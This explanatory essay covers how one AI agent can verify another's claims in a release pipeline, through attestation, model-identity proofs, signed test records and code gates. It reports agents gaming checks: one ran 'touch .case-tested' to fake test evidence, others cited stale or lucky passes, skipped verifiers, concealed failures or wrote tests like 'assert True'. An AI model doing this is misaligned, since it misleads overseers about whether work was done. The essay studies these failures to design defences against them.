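A machine starts in layers, and each layer measures the next before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), and the bootloader measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to change its own measurement, because a tampered version could then hide the change. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

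If the reference values come from the company that wrote the test service, a match shows that the company's software is running, but not that it reports results honestly. To check that, the release agent's company would have to inspect the source code, build it and compute the hash itself, or trust somebody who had.

These steps identify the software the service is running, but the release agent needs its test results. To link the results to that software, the service can create a signing key inside the TEE and include the public key in the data that the processor signs. If the TEE has kept the private key secret, a later record with a valid signature from that key, such as "214 passed, commit 9f2c", must have come from the measured software.

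Attestation can also make it possible to run the tests elsewhere without revealing the credentials they need to the machine's operator. Birkholz and colleagues describe data owners who release confidential data only to a machine that passes attestation. The owner of the test credentials could release them under the same condition.

### The Entity Attestation Token

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a standard format for these messages. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9711 in 2025. An EAT is a set of claims protected against forgery and alteration, normally by a signature. The simplest example in the RFC contains a nonce, a serial number, a manufacturer's number, and the name and version of the software. A name and a version are only labels, so a receiver that must identify exactly what is running should also require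 a software measurement.

EAT has no mandatory claims, and a receiver normally ignores any claim it does not understand, whereas SLSA recommends rejecting unknown build parameters. Groups that use EAT for a particular purpose therefore write a profile that specifies the claims and the cryptography. The standard also sets no minimum protection for the signing key. Some implementations keep the key in an attack-resistant chip and others rely on ordinary software, so a valid EAT does not by itself show that a TEE was involved.

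Both the machine's evidence and the verifier's result can be EATs. The verifier may reduce a list of software measurements to a single pass or fail, and it may also forward claims it never checked. Lundblade and colleagues leave these choices to each verifier's policy. If a result includes the claim that the service runs version 3.1.4, the release agent has to know that policy to tell whether the verifier checked the version number.

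### How protected processors fail

Hardware attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) cites an attack called TEE.fail that extracted attestation keys from fully patched SEV-SNP and TDX systems. The attack used an interposer, a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that never ran, and it will pass every check by the verifier.

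The attacker needs physical access, which the coding agent's company has if the server is in its own building. TEEs therefore protect better against a remote intruder or a dishonest cloud administrator than against somebody who can open the machine. The release agent's company could insist on a data centre that neither company controls, but its verifier would then have to recognise particular machines, because a manufacturer's certificate covers every genuine chip, including any in an attacker's possession. Birkholz and colleagues suggest storing the keys of individual devices, or having the machines' owner issue its own certificates for them.

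Other attacks do not tamper with the hardware. In a side-channel attack, a program outside the TEE infers secrets from traces such as timing or memory access patterns. Flaws in the firmware beneath the TEE can also undermine it. Siddique lists both among the risks that attestation does not remove. He has little reason to exaggerate them, since his employer, OPAQUE, sells confidential computing (computing inside TEEs).

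Attestation usually describes the software as it was at launch. If a malicious test file exploits a bug and takes control of the service an hour after launch, the software measurement does not change. A new nonce doesn't help, because it only shows that the processor signed the measurement recently, and the measurement itself may be old. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft for public review, describes attestation during operation as "largely undefined". A test service is especially exposed because it runs other people's code. SLSA's rule that the build steps must have no access to the signing key is therefore just as necessary inside a TEE.

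### TRACE: a record of the conditions an agent ran under

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification that applies attestation to agents. A TRACE record describes the software, hardware and rules under which an agent ran. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the Foundation would provide neutral governance. The announcement lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers with OPAQUE, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that OPAQUE developed the specification with their support. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but the magazine reports that the Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition.

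OPAQUE sells confidential computing, and AMD and Intel sell the processors, so these backers would gain if customers demanded hardware attestation. Siddique openly describes a business model with a free format and a commercial authority that vouches for records at scale. He concedes that such an authority could concentrate trust again, and that the largest implementer's needs tend to shape a format.

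Most of TRACE consists of existing standards. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on the Python package index, gives a sample record for a payments agent:

| Part of the record | What the sample contains | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Profile name and time of issue | EAT |
| Subject | The agent's name | SPIFFE, a naming scheme for running software |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | AIBOM, an inventory of AI components |
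| Runtime | Processor type and software measurement | EAT |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the runtime enforces them | None listed |
| Data class | "confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | One hash and a count of three calls | MCP and A2A |
| Build provenance | SLSA level, builder and a hash | SLSA |
| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict and address | EAR, a draft format for attestation results |
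| Transparency | Address of an entry in a public log | SCITT |

The record also includes a public key. The sample would fail a simple freshness check because its issue time is in June 2025 but its log address is dated June 2026.

The reference software, cMCP, is a gateway between an agent and its MCP tools. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the gateway measures its own code, policy and configuration before serving the first call. It then allows, denies or redacts each call and adds the decision to a hash-chained log. At the end of the session, it signs a TRACE record with a key that stays in the TEE. If the operator had swapped the approved policy for a laxer one, the policy hash in the record would differ from the approved hash.

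The release agent would need to read several fields before relying on such a record:

- In software mode, which runs on any computer, the gateway signs records that have no hardware evidence behind them.
- The gateway can also use a TPM, a separate security chip that stores and signs hashes but depends on other software to supply them. AgenTrust rates this "medium" and SEV-SNP and TDX "high". On default settings, however, the gateway looks for a TPM before it looks for either of those, and uses the first thing it finds.
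- In advisory mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call and lets it through. In silent mode, it doesn't log it either.
- An attestation stays valid for 24 hours by default.

Both the specification and the gateway are developer previews. By July 2026, the project had checked its verifiers against genuine AMD evidence from an Azure machine and Intel evidence from a Google one, but not against genuine TPM evidence. TRACE's page lists Nvidia's H100 graphics processor as supported, while the gateway's documentation lists that support as planned. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. That figure can include automated installations, so it does not show how many companies use TRACE.

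In the running example, the largest gap is at the tool server. Siddique states that a record now covers which tools the agent called and the policy decision on each call, and that attesting the tool server is later work. The record could therefore show that the gateway permitted a request to run the test suite, but not that the tests passed.

The model field has a similar problem. The sample names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights, but a gateway that calls the model through Anthropic's API has no access to the weights, so someone else would have to supply the hash.

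### Checking which model replied

The model's identity matters to the release agent because some models' success reports are far more reliable than others', as the Terminal-Bench runs showed. A provider can save money by serving a cheaper model under a better one's name. Guan cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services in 187 research papers. The services' performance differed from the official models' by up to 47%, and about 46% of the evaluated endpoints failed an identity test.

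A provider could run the model in a TEE and attest a hash of the weights, but the receiver would then depend on the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this and also keeps the weights private. For a model's reply, the statement to prove is roughly:

there are weights W such that C(W) = c and M(W, x) = y

Here c is a published fingerprint of the weights, C is the function that computes it, x is the input, y is the reply, and M is the model's computation, including its settings. The provider rewrites that computation as a very large system of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying the equations. The verifier checks the proof against c, x and y, without seeing the weights or running the model. The verifier still needs a trustworthy source for c, just as a verifier of hardware needs reference values.

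zkLLM (2024) constructs such proofs for a language model's entire computation, and zkAgent (2026) extends the approach to agents. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the paper that introduced NabaOS, describes zkLLM as thousands of times slower than running the model alone. At a factor of 1,000, proving a ten-second reply would take nearly three hours. Basu puts zkAgent at minutes per query and notes that proving usually needs specialised hardware. These are second-hand figures from an advocate of a rival method, so they indicate the scale of the cost at best.

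Basu considers personal assistants that must answer within a second. But a release already held up for three hours by a test suite could be delayed a few more minutes for one proof. Proving a whole coding session would take much longer, since an agent may call its model hundreds of times. If each proof took five minutes, 200 proofs made one after another would take almost 17 hours.

TOPLOC (2025) checks for model substitution with less computation. The provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating text. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the fingerprint. TOPLOC makes the fingerprint by fitting a polynomial to selected activations, so the verifier can tolerate the slight differences between hardware and still detect large ones. An ordinary hash would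 not work because any difference in the numbers would change it.

This method doesn't require anyone to construct a proof, and a model processes a finished text faster than it generates one. But the verifier needs the weights and a computer able to run them, which limits the method to open-weight models and to auditors whom the provider trusts with a copy of the weights.

A verifier can cut the cost further by checking only some replies, as a system called SPEX does for large batches. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model in a fraction f of its replies, n random checks find at least one substitution with probability

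1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

provided that each check is reliable. With f = 5%, 60 checks would expose the provider about 95% of the time. That may deter cheating over a long contract, but it says little about the one reply on which today's release depends.

### A correctly computed falsehood

Suppose the coding agent runs the full suite and 3 of the 214 tests fail, but its model reads the output and writes "all 214 tests pass". A zero-knowledge proof could establish that the advertised model, with unchanged weights, produced exactly those words from that input. An attestation could establish that the approved runtime was running on a genuine processor. Both would be valid even though the message is false. Basu makes the same point about zero-knowledge proofs, noting that a model can compute a hallucination correctly.

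The release agent can use the proof to decide which model's error rate to apply in Bayes' rule. Beyond that, the proof has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim about the tests, because the provider can prove that the model produced a reply as easily when the reply is false as when it is true.

The result is different if the attested program is the test runner. "The tests passed" means that this runner exited with zero when given this code, so a trustworthy report of that run is direct evidence for the claim, though the tests themselves may be weak. If the release agent's company can attest only one component, it should choose the test service rather than the coding agent. A gate can then check the service's signed record for a result such as "3 failed" instead of relying on the model's summary.

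### Proofs about another firm's records

The coding agent's company may not want to hand over that record, because test names can reveal unreleased features or customers' data. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre announced in November 2026, is working on claims about confidential records. It has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British public research agency.

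CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier it has never dealt with. The supplier's agent claims that its product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and the company is financially stable. The records that could support these claims are trade secrets. Human auditors now verify such claims, but CCTI considers this too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It hypothesizes that cryptographic proofs would let such agents reach agreements that they otherwise would not.

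In this plan, an attestation first ties each piece of data to its source, and a proof then combines the attested data without disclosing them. For the carbon footprint, the supplier's meters might sign 12 monthly readings that total 840 tonnes, and its production system might sign a count of 400,000 parts, which gives 2.1 kilograms per part. If the manufacturer's limit is 2.5 kilograms, the supplier can prove that it holds validly signed figures whose ratio is below that limit. The manufacturer learns that the supplier meets the limit, but not the factory's output or the exact footprint.

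The coding agent's company could use the same method to prove that an attested test service signed a record with zero failures for the code in the published package, without revealing the names of the tests. With PCM's salted commitments, by contrast, the receiver sees the revealed command in full.

The goal of CCTI is to remove the need for trusted intermediaries. Signatures and proofs can replace the auditor who adds up the readings, but can hardly replace the one who visits the factory. If the supplier runs half its machines on an unmetered generator, the signatures and proof will be valid but the footprint will be wrong, so the manufacturer still has to trust whoever installed the meters. Another hope for CCTI is that agents will be able to prove their reasoning, but proving that a given model produced an argument would not show that the argument is sound.

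Some claims are too vague to prove. "Financially stable" has no formula, so two agents would first have to agree on one, such as a minimum ratio of cash to short-term debt.

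## Old, selective and uninformative records

A coding agent can mislead a receiver without forging anything. Its test records may be genuine but out of date, picked from among many, or produced by tests that check nothing.

### A pass from before the code changed

Suppose a test suite passes at 10:00, the coding agent edits a file at 10:05, and the suite fails at 10:10. At 10:12 the agent claims that the tests passed and attaches the record from 10:00.

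PCM would judge this claim proven. Its five-minute limit on old messages doesn't help, because the signer dates the message 10:12 regardless of how old the attached records are. The claim also remains true as PCM defines it, since it states only that the log contains a record of a successful run. If R(t) is the set of records in the log at time t, an append-only log guarantees that

R(10:00) ⊆ R(10:12)

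so the record of the pass is still there after the failure. The statement that has become false is "the latest run passed", and PCM 0.1 has no claim type for that.

This explains all ten false messages that PCM accepted in Ghosh's final benchmark run. In five, a test suite had passed and then failed after a code change. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first write. Ghosh had documented this limit beforehand but still labelled the messages false, because the benchmark judged test claims by the suite's latest run and file claims by the file's contents when the agent sent the message.

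### Checking that a pass still applies

The simplest remedy is to set a maximum age for the evidence. Ghosh recommends measuring age from the oldest record attached to the claim, because a sender can always add newer ones. With a limit of ten minutes, the release agent would refuse the 10:00 pass. The limit is hard to set for long test suites because the oldest record for a test claim is the decision to allow the command, which the signer writes before the tests start. A three-hour suite therefore needs a limit of more than three hours, and the coding agent could change the code several times in that time.

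A receiver can refuse any evidence that predates the last code change if it has the time of that change. If a repository server recorded a push at 10:05, the release agent would have reason to refuse the 10:00 pass, however short the interval. The time has to come from the server because the coding agent can put any date on a commit. The test run must also have started after the change, since a suite that ran from 10:00 to 13:00 may have tested the old file.

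Comparing hashes avoids the problem of timing. For a written file, the release agent can hash its own copy and compare it with the claim, which rules out a later change. Ghosh has designed, but not built, a similar check for tests. The coding agent names a commit, and the executor copies that commit's files into a new folder that the coding agent cannot write to. The executor runs the suite there and records a hash of the files, which the release agent compares with the version it is about to publish. Hashing the coding agent's own working folder would be weaker, because Git's hash leaves out files it is told to ignore. These could include `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically and which can change the result.

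Even with identical files, the tests might no longer pass, because an outside service or a downloaded package may have changed. To check, the release agent can send the test service a fresh random challenge, like the nonce in remote attestation, and ask it to run the suite and sign the result together with the challenge. The challenge shows only that the signature is recent, so the service must also start a new run when the challenge arrives. PCM has no such challenge, since the random number in its messages comes from the signer and serves only to detect repeats. With a challenge, the release agent has to wait for a full run and cannot reuse a result produced for another receiver.

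### Separate dates for signature, calibration and evidence

Some claims depend on documents instead of test runs. For example, the coding agent might cite a payment provider's website to claim that the provider still accepts an old type of card token. A fact-checking service could sign a confirmation today using a page it fetched in June. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for such checks that dates the signature and the evidence separately.

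The receipt contains the checker's verdict (verified, contradicted, indeterminate or not evaluated), a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the result of any adversarial testing. A published rule turns these into "act" or "halt". The receipt includes a hash of the rule, so the receiver can find the right version and repeat this step. The current rule gives "act" only if the checker verified the claim with enough confidence and the claim withstood adversarial testing.

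The receipt can go out of date in three ways:

| Part | Date in the receipt | What the receiver does when it is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Expiry date | Halts |
| Calibration, the tests on a reference dataset that give the confidence score its meaning | Valid-until date | Should ask for a new check, but may accept the receipt under its own policy |
| Evidence | Time when the checker fetched its oldest source | May use the receipt to audit past actions, but not to approve new ones |

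With a single expiry date, the checker would have to renew everything as often as the part that ages fastest.

In the June 2026 version, Krausz let the issuer declare how long its evidence stayed valid. The current version records the retrieval time instead, so the receiver can set its own maximum age. This is an improvement, but the issuer still writes the retrieval time, and nothing outside the receipt confirms it.

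The draft's verification steps also don't compare the retrieval time with the time of issue. Its sample receipt was issued on 31 May 2025 but lists sources retrieved on 1 September 2026, so the checker would have signed its verdict 15 months before fetching the evidence. The sample is only an illustration, but a release agent would need to add this comparison to catch a real receipt with the same fault.

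Krausz's proposal is an active individual Internet-Draft, according to its official page, and has no assigned stream, the track on which a document would become an RFC. Version 03 is dated 1 October 2026 and expires on 4 April 2027. No working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted it. To consider adoption, a group's chairs would first mark the draft as a candidate and then issue a call for adoption, according to the IETF's list of draft states. The draft has also had little independent testing. One outside developer reported that his checker agreed with 40 of 44 test cases for the evidence rules. Krausz attributes the four disagreements to errors in the test cases, but nobody has reported a run on a corrected set.

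### One pass out of ten

Suppose the payments code is still faulty, and the only test that should catch the fault wrongly passes 10% of the time. If the coding agent runs the test ten times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An agent that runs a test several times can send the record of one pass and leave out the failures. That record may be recent, carry the test service's signature and name exactly the right files. The agent may do this without intending to deceive anyone, since developers often rerun flaky tests until they pass.

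A passing test is much weaker evidence that a fix works if the agent can choose which run to report. Suppose 70% of fixes work, a working fix always passes, and a broken fix passes 10% of the time, independently on each run. A pass from a single run agreed in advance raises the probability that the fix works from 70% to 96%. If the agent can pick a pass from any of ten runs, the probability rises only to 78%. An inclusion proof cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows that one record is in the log but not what else the log contains.

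Linked records can expose some omissions. Each record includes its position in the agent's session and the hash of the record before it. If the coding agent discloses records 5, 6 and 8, the release agent can see that record 7 is missing, and renumbering record 8 would change its hash. But the links don't reveal records missing from either end, so the coding agent could disclose records 5 and 6 and omit everything after them.

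PCM's log already links records in this way, but receivers can't yet use the links to detect omissions. In Ghosh's unbuilt design, the signer would add to each message the number and hash of the latest record in the sender's session. The sender would have to disclose every record from the cited test run to the latest one. In the earlier example, these would include the failure at 10:10, so the claim would fail. If a later shell command had failed or had no recorded result, the claim would be unproven until the agent revealed the command.

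This design would catch an outdated pass but not a lucky one. If nine runs fail and the tenth passes, the agent doesn't have to disclose the failures, because it must disclose only what comes after the pass. Ghosh acknowledges that the design misses earlier flaky runs and runs in other sessions. The design also adds about 1 KB to the message for each later record. If an agent made 40 more tool calls, each producing a decision record and a result record, it would add about 80 KB to a message of about 4 KB.

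The release agent can guard against lucky passes by choosing which runs count before they start. If it orders three runs from the test service and requires all three to pass, the faulty code, which passes one run in ten, gets through only one time in a thousand. The release agent also has to limit resubmissions, or the coding agent can keep trying. Alternatively, the test service can count its runs of each version across all sessions and sign the count with the result. The coding agent could reset that count by changing a comment in the code, so the release agent should also check the counts for other recent versions.

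To prevent omissions, Krausz requires the checker to list every source it considered and include a hash of each one whose content it received. Krausz acknowledges that nothing in the receipt can reveal a missing source. But omitting one breaks an explicit rule, so an auditor who later finds the source has clear grounds to hold the checker responsible.

### Tests that check nothing

Suppose the coding agent adds this test for refunds:

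```
def test_refund():
    assert True
```

The test passes whatever the refund code does. An executor could run it once, on the exact commit and minutes before the release, and every record would be complete and accurate. But the pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is as likely with broken code as with working code. Ghosh discusses suites that test nothing as a limit of PCM but leaves them out of the benchmark, so the benchmark results don't show how often such suites would mislead a receiver.

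Cryptography cannot detect the problem. A signature check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so its result is the same whether or not the code works.

The release agent can instead choose the tests. It can keep its own suite where the coding agent can't edit it, and have the test service run that suite on the submitted code. If the coding agent can't read the suite either, it can't write code just to pass those tests.

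The release agent can also check whether the coding agent's tests can fail. A test for the payment bug should fail on the version before the fix. For a broader check, the release team can plant faults in working code and count how many the suite catches. If it catches eight out of ten, broken code passes about 20% of the time, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 5. This estimate holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to catch as real ones.

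### Accurate receipts for wrong data

A receipt can also correctly record a tool's wrong answer. Suppose the coding agent runs a security scanner whose database is a year old. The scanner finds no known vulnerabilities in the payments library, and the runtime signs a receipt that matches this output. The release agent can verify that the scan took place, but the library may contain a flaw that researchers discovered last month.

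Krausz gives a real example of an accurate record that could mislead. Over nineteen days, one observer sent a web server frequent requests and counted 3,008 "too many requests" replies. Another observer checked the same address once a day over the same period and received none. The replies resulted from the first observer's request rate, not a fault in the server. The draft therefore requires anyone who publishes a count of negative results to list the status codes behind it. It also requires a checker to report a failure of its own tools separately from a finding about the claim.

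The second observer's record made it possible to identify the cause. A release agent can similarly compare results from two scanners, but this helps much less if both use the same outdated database. Krausz's receipts can include the number of web domains the sources came from, but this is only a rough guide to independence, since three news sites that reprint one press release count as three domains.

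The checker can also reach the wrong verdict from good sources. Krausz reports that in May 2026 an earlier version of a working implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. A valid signature on a verdict from such a system is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### What full disclosure reveals

Exposing omissions requires senders to disclose more records, which can contain private information. Each disclosed PCM record includes its type and time, and may also include the tool's name, the person who approved an action or a server the agent contacted. In the example with 40 later tool calls, the release agent's company would receive 80 extra records. These might reveal that the coding agent had used a payroll tool or contacted a law firm.

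The arguments of those calls would stay hidden unless the coding agent chose to reveal them. But under Ghosh's design, if a later shell command failed, the test claim would stay unproven until the agent revealed that command, which might contain a password. The agent can't take back the disclosure, and others can use the signed message to trace it to the agent. Ghosh advises senders to disclose only what each claim needs, which conflicts with requiring every later record.

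The coding agent could run the tests in a separate session, so that disclosing the whole session would reveal almost nothing besides the tests. But failed runs in other sessions would stay hidden.

For sensitive claims, Krausz lets the receipt contain a hash instead of the text. Unlike PCM, the draft doesn't add a random salt, so anyone with a list of customers could test guesses such as "Jane Smith has missed a loan payment". If the receipt lists its sources, it includes their full web addresses, which may reveal the subject.

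The test service could disclose less by signing a summary, for example that it ran this version once across all sessions and that the run passed. The release agent would learn the number of attempts without seeing any other records, but it would have to trust that the service had counted every run.

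## Setting and enforcing evidence requirements

Before the release agent can require a record, the pipeline's designer has to decide which claims need one, weighing the resources each kind of evidence takes against the harm a false claim could do. The designer then has to prevent the agents from skipping the requirement.

### Starting from the action

The harm a false claim can do depends on the action it triggers. A false report that "all tests pass" wastes a few minutes if it only moves a ticket to another column, but if it triggers the release of a payments library, a bug could charge customers twice.

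Suppose 2% of the coding agent's pass reports are false, and a broken release costs $50,000 to repair. Acting on the agent's word then costs an average of

0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

per release. A $20 run on an independent test service that exposes nearly all false reports is well worth the money. For a spelling correction in the documentation, where a mistake might cost $50, the average loss is $1 and the run isn't worth it. If nobody can reverse the action, or if one mistake could ruin the company, the designer should demand more than this average suggests.

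The next step is to find the evidence that takes the least effort to produce and would still expose a false claim. This depends on how the claim could be false. A hash of the code exposes a mix-up between versions but not an invented result. A signed record of the command, the commit and the result exposes both, and takes little extra work once the service has run the test suite. Hardware attestation of the test service would add protection against whoever operates it, but is probably not worth the effort if the release team operates the service itself.

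Case is a pipeline of AI agents for fixing bugs, made by the authentication software company WorkOS. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, every task lists in advance the artifacts that a verifying agent must produce. A "tiny" profile skips independent verification for documentation, typos and mechanical configuration changes. That makes sense for typos, but a one-line configuration change can switch off a test or a payment check. Having ordinary code choose the profile based on which files changed would be safer, because an agent that chooses its own profile also decides how much evidence it must provide.

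### A requirements table for a release pipeline

Suppose a review agent now reads the coding agent's change before the release agent publishes it. The designer could set these requirements, with time limits adjusted to the product:

| Claim | Required evidence | Who writes it | Maximum age | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: "The fix is in commit 9f2c" | Commit identifier and list of changed files | Repository server | Must be the latest commit | Review does not start |
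| Coding agent: "All tests pass" | Signed record of the agreed command, with commit, exit code and test counts | Test service | Same commit, run started within 24 hours | Gate orders a run and waits |
| Coding agent: "The new test catches the bug" | Records of the test failing on the old code and passing on the new | Test service | Same commit | Change returns to the coding agent |
| Coding agent: "I read every file that uses this function" | Receipts for the files it opened | Agent's runtime | Same session | Review agent gets the claim marked as the sender's word |
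| Review agent: "No serious problems" | Verdict on this commit, with receipts for the files opened | Review agent writes the verdict, its runtime the receipts | Same commit | Gate blocks the release and orders a new review |
| Review agent: "No known vulnerabilities" | Scan result with the date of the scanner's database | Scanning service | Database updated within 24 hours | Gate blocks the release and orders a new scan |
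| Release agent: "The manager approved this release" | Signed approval of this commit | Approval system | 24 hours | Gate blocks the release and asks the manager |
| Release agent: "The new version is live" | Hash of the package downloaded from the public registry | Separate download service | 10 minutes | No announcement, and a person gets an alert |

Most rows tie the evidence to a commit, so any later edit invalidates it. The test record also has a time limit in case an outside service changes.

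The receipts for opened files cannot show that an agent understood what it read, but they would have exposed many of the false claims of complete review that Smyth and colleagues found. The review agent's verdict is an opinion, so no record can prove it correct, and the designer should not let a release depend on it alone.

The last column applies only when evidence is missing. If the test service has recorded a failure, the gate should send the change back to the coding agent rather than order another run, because a flaky test could pass the second time.

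### Building the gate

A gate for the test claim can be a few lines of code between the coding agent's message and the release:

```
def gate(message):
    try:
        report = parse(message, RELEASE_SCHEMA)
        record = verify(report.test_record, TEST_SERVICE_KEY)
        return (record.command == "pytest tests"
                and record.commit == commit_to_publish()
                and record.exit_code == 0
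                and record.not_run == 0
                and hours_since(record.started) <= 24)
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The function `parse` raises an error if a required field is missing or has the wrong type, and `verify` raises one if the signature is invalid. The last two lines make blocking the default, so the gate blocks if anything goes wrong, including a bug in the gate itself that raises an error.

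The gate should run before the release agent's model reads the message. Confident wording or a planted instruction can sway a model, but it can't change the result of comparing two commit identifiers. The credential for publishing packages must be readable only by the code behind the gate. If the release agent can read it, it can publish from its own shell without calling the gate.

Both companies or teams need to agree on the required fields. In PCM, the sender and the receiver each hold a copy of a schema document, which can list the types of claim that a request must prove. The message gives the schema's name and a hash of the document, so anyone who deletes a requirement creates a different schema with a different hash. Ghosh's verifier also reports which checks the caller skipped, for instance because the software had no list of past messages. The receiver may use a result with any skipped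 check only for an audit and must not act on it.

Some claims are worth passing on without proof, such as the coding agent's suspicion that a timeout is too short. The gate can put these in a separate field and mark them "sender's word", a status the sender cannot edit and later agents' software can keep attached. Bronder's experiment with the "unchecked" tool result suggested that a label alone is weak protection, so the gate also has to block any action that requires proof but relies on such a claim.

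A required field can still contain incorrect content. Harvey's *Experiments in Agentic AI, Part III* describes a small pipeline that answers questions about Beatles lyrics. One agent must return its findings as JSON items with four fields: task, song, quotation and theme. The pipeline ignores output it cannot parse, and a validating agent deletes unsupported sentences before an editing agent polishes the text.

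In Harvey's sample run, the validator removed two quotations credited to the wrong song. The final report still credits two lines from "Yer Blues" to "For No One", although Harvey concludes that every claim in it is traceable to the lyrics. The format required a song title, but the pipeline, as Harvey describes it, did not search that song's lyrics for the quotation. A plain text search would have caught all four errors. A release gate would make the same mistake if it checked that the commit field was filled in without comparing the commit with the code about to ship.

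### Instructions in a prompt and rules in code

A designer could instead write "always run the full test suite before reporting" in the coding agent's prompt. This takes a minute and often works. *Case Statement* (Nisi, 2026) describes the results of building the WorkOS pipeline that way.

In the first version, an orchestrating agent worked from a long document that specified which agent to run next and when to retry. The orchestrator usually followed it, but sometimes skipped the verifier, and sometimes retried a failed agent four times when the limit was one. Nisi moved these decisions into an ordinary program, which chooses the next phase and counts the retries. Models still write, test and review the code.

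The evidence requirement failed too. Before opening a pull request, an agent had to show that it had run the tests by sending their output to a script, which would record a hash of the output in a marker file. One agent instead ran `touch .case-tested`, which creates an empty file with the required name. The pipeline found the file, and the pull request went through although no tests had run. Nisi says the agent had learned that the file needed to exist and found the shortest way to create it. He does not think it was malicious.

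Nisi then changed the script to require test output, read the numbers of passes and failures from it, and store them with the hash. According to the documentation of WorkOS's *Case*, the script now rejects a bare `touch`. Another script requires recent browser screenshots as proof of manual testing, and a third does not mark a review as complete while it has critical findings.

Nisi overstates the security of the new markers by calling them tamper-proof. The agent still supplies the test output, so it could presumably send invented text in the right format and receive a marker with a correct hash of that text. The fix prevents the shortcut the agent took, but the only evidence that the tests ran still comes from the agent. A test service that ran the suite and signed the result itself would remove this reliance on the agent.

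Nisi gives no failure rates for either version. Other studies have measured the effects of instructions and of enforcement, but not for the same rule. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, telling agents to report anomalies and not to guess lowered the rate of concealed failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. In DREAMS, a combination of code checks and model judges raised the share of essential steps that succeeded from 81% to 100% on one difficult problem, but used about 13 times as many tokens.

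A rule as simple as "no release without a signed record of this commit" is better enforced in code than by instructing a model, and this choice doesn't need an experiment. Working code applies the rule to every message, while a model follows it with some probability that varies with session length and prompt wording. Instructions remain useful for requirements that code cannot express, such as "look for edge cases the tests miss".

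### Missing and mistaken verification

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured how often verification goes wrong when agents work together. They analysed 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes. The resulting classification is called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Three of its modes concern verification:

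| Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| The run ended before the work was complete | 6.2% |
| Nobody verified the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| Somebody verified the result but got it wrong | 9.1% |

Together these make up 23.5%, the smallest of MAST's three categories. The other two cover system design and misalignment between agents. The share probably understates the value of verification, because a good final check could also have caught errors in the other categories.

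Mistaken verification was slightly more common than missing verification, so adding a verifying agent is not enough. These agents often made only superficial checks, even when prompted to be thorough. In one experiment, Cemri and colleagues added a verification step and task success rose by 15.6%. Most runs used models from the time of GPT-4o, so the exact failure shares are weak evidence about current agents.

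In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantive evidence. A gate that tests only whether an evidence field contains text would let the same error through.

### Checking every step with a model

If a final check misses errors, a designer might add a check after every step. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six multi-agent frameworks, using competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that can search the web. At each step the system generated three continuations, and a verifier selected one to keep. Some trials applied the verifier to every agent's output, and others applied it to each full round of work.

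The researchers compared three kinds of verifier. A judge model read the candidates and chose among them. A reward model, trained to score finished answers, gave each a number, as did a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. With six frameworks, three sets of questions and two levels of checking, each verifier had 36 settings. Counting from the published averages gives:

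| Verifier | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model (GPT-5-mini) | 29 of 36 | 7 of 36 |
| Reward model | 22 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

In the remaining setting, the process reward model left accuracy unchanged. The researchers conclude that checking intermediate steps does not consistently help. That is fair for the three verifiers taken together, but the judge raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. The changes ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 12.2. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than 3 points, and the researchers ran each setting just three times.

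Venkataramani and colleagues advise matching the level of checking to the framework, but their results support this only weakly. For example, they write that a framework in which agents debate benefits more consistently from checks on full rounds, especially when a judge does the checking. But in their figures, the judge raised that framework's accuracy on both mathematics sets when it checked every agent's output and lowered it on both when it checked full rounds.

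Giving the judge more to read didn't reliably help. Judges that saw only the current step did about as well as judges that saw the full history. For one framework, a summary of about 650 tokens gave slightly better results on the mathematics sets than a history of about 8,800 tokens, but worse ones on GAIA. A designer who uses a judge at a handoff can therefore start with a short, relevant extract.

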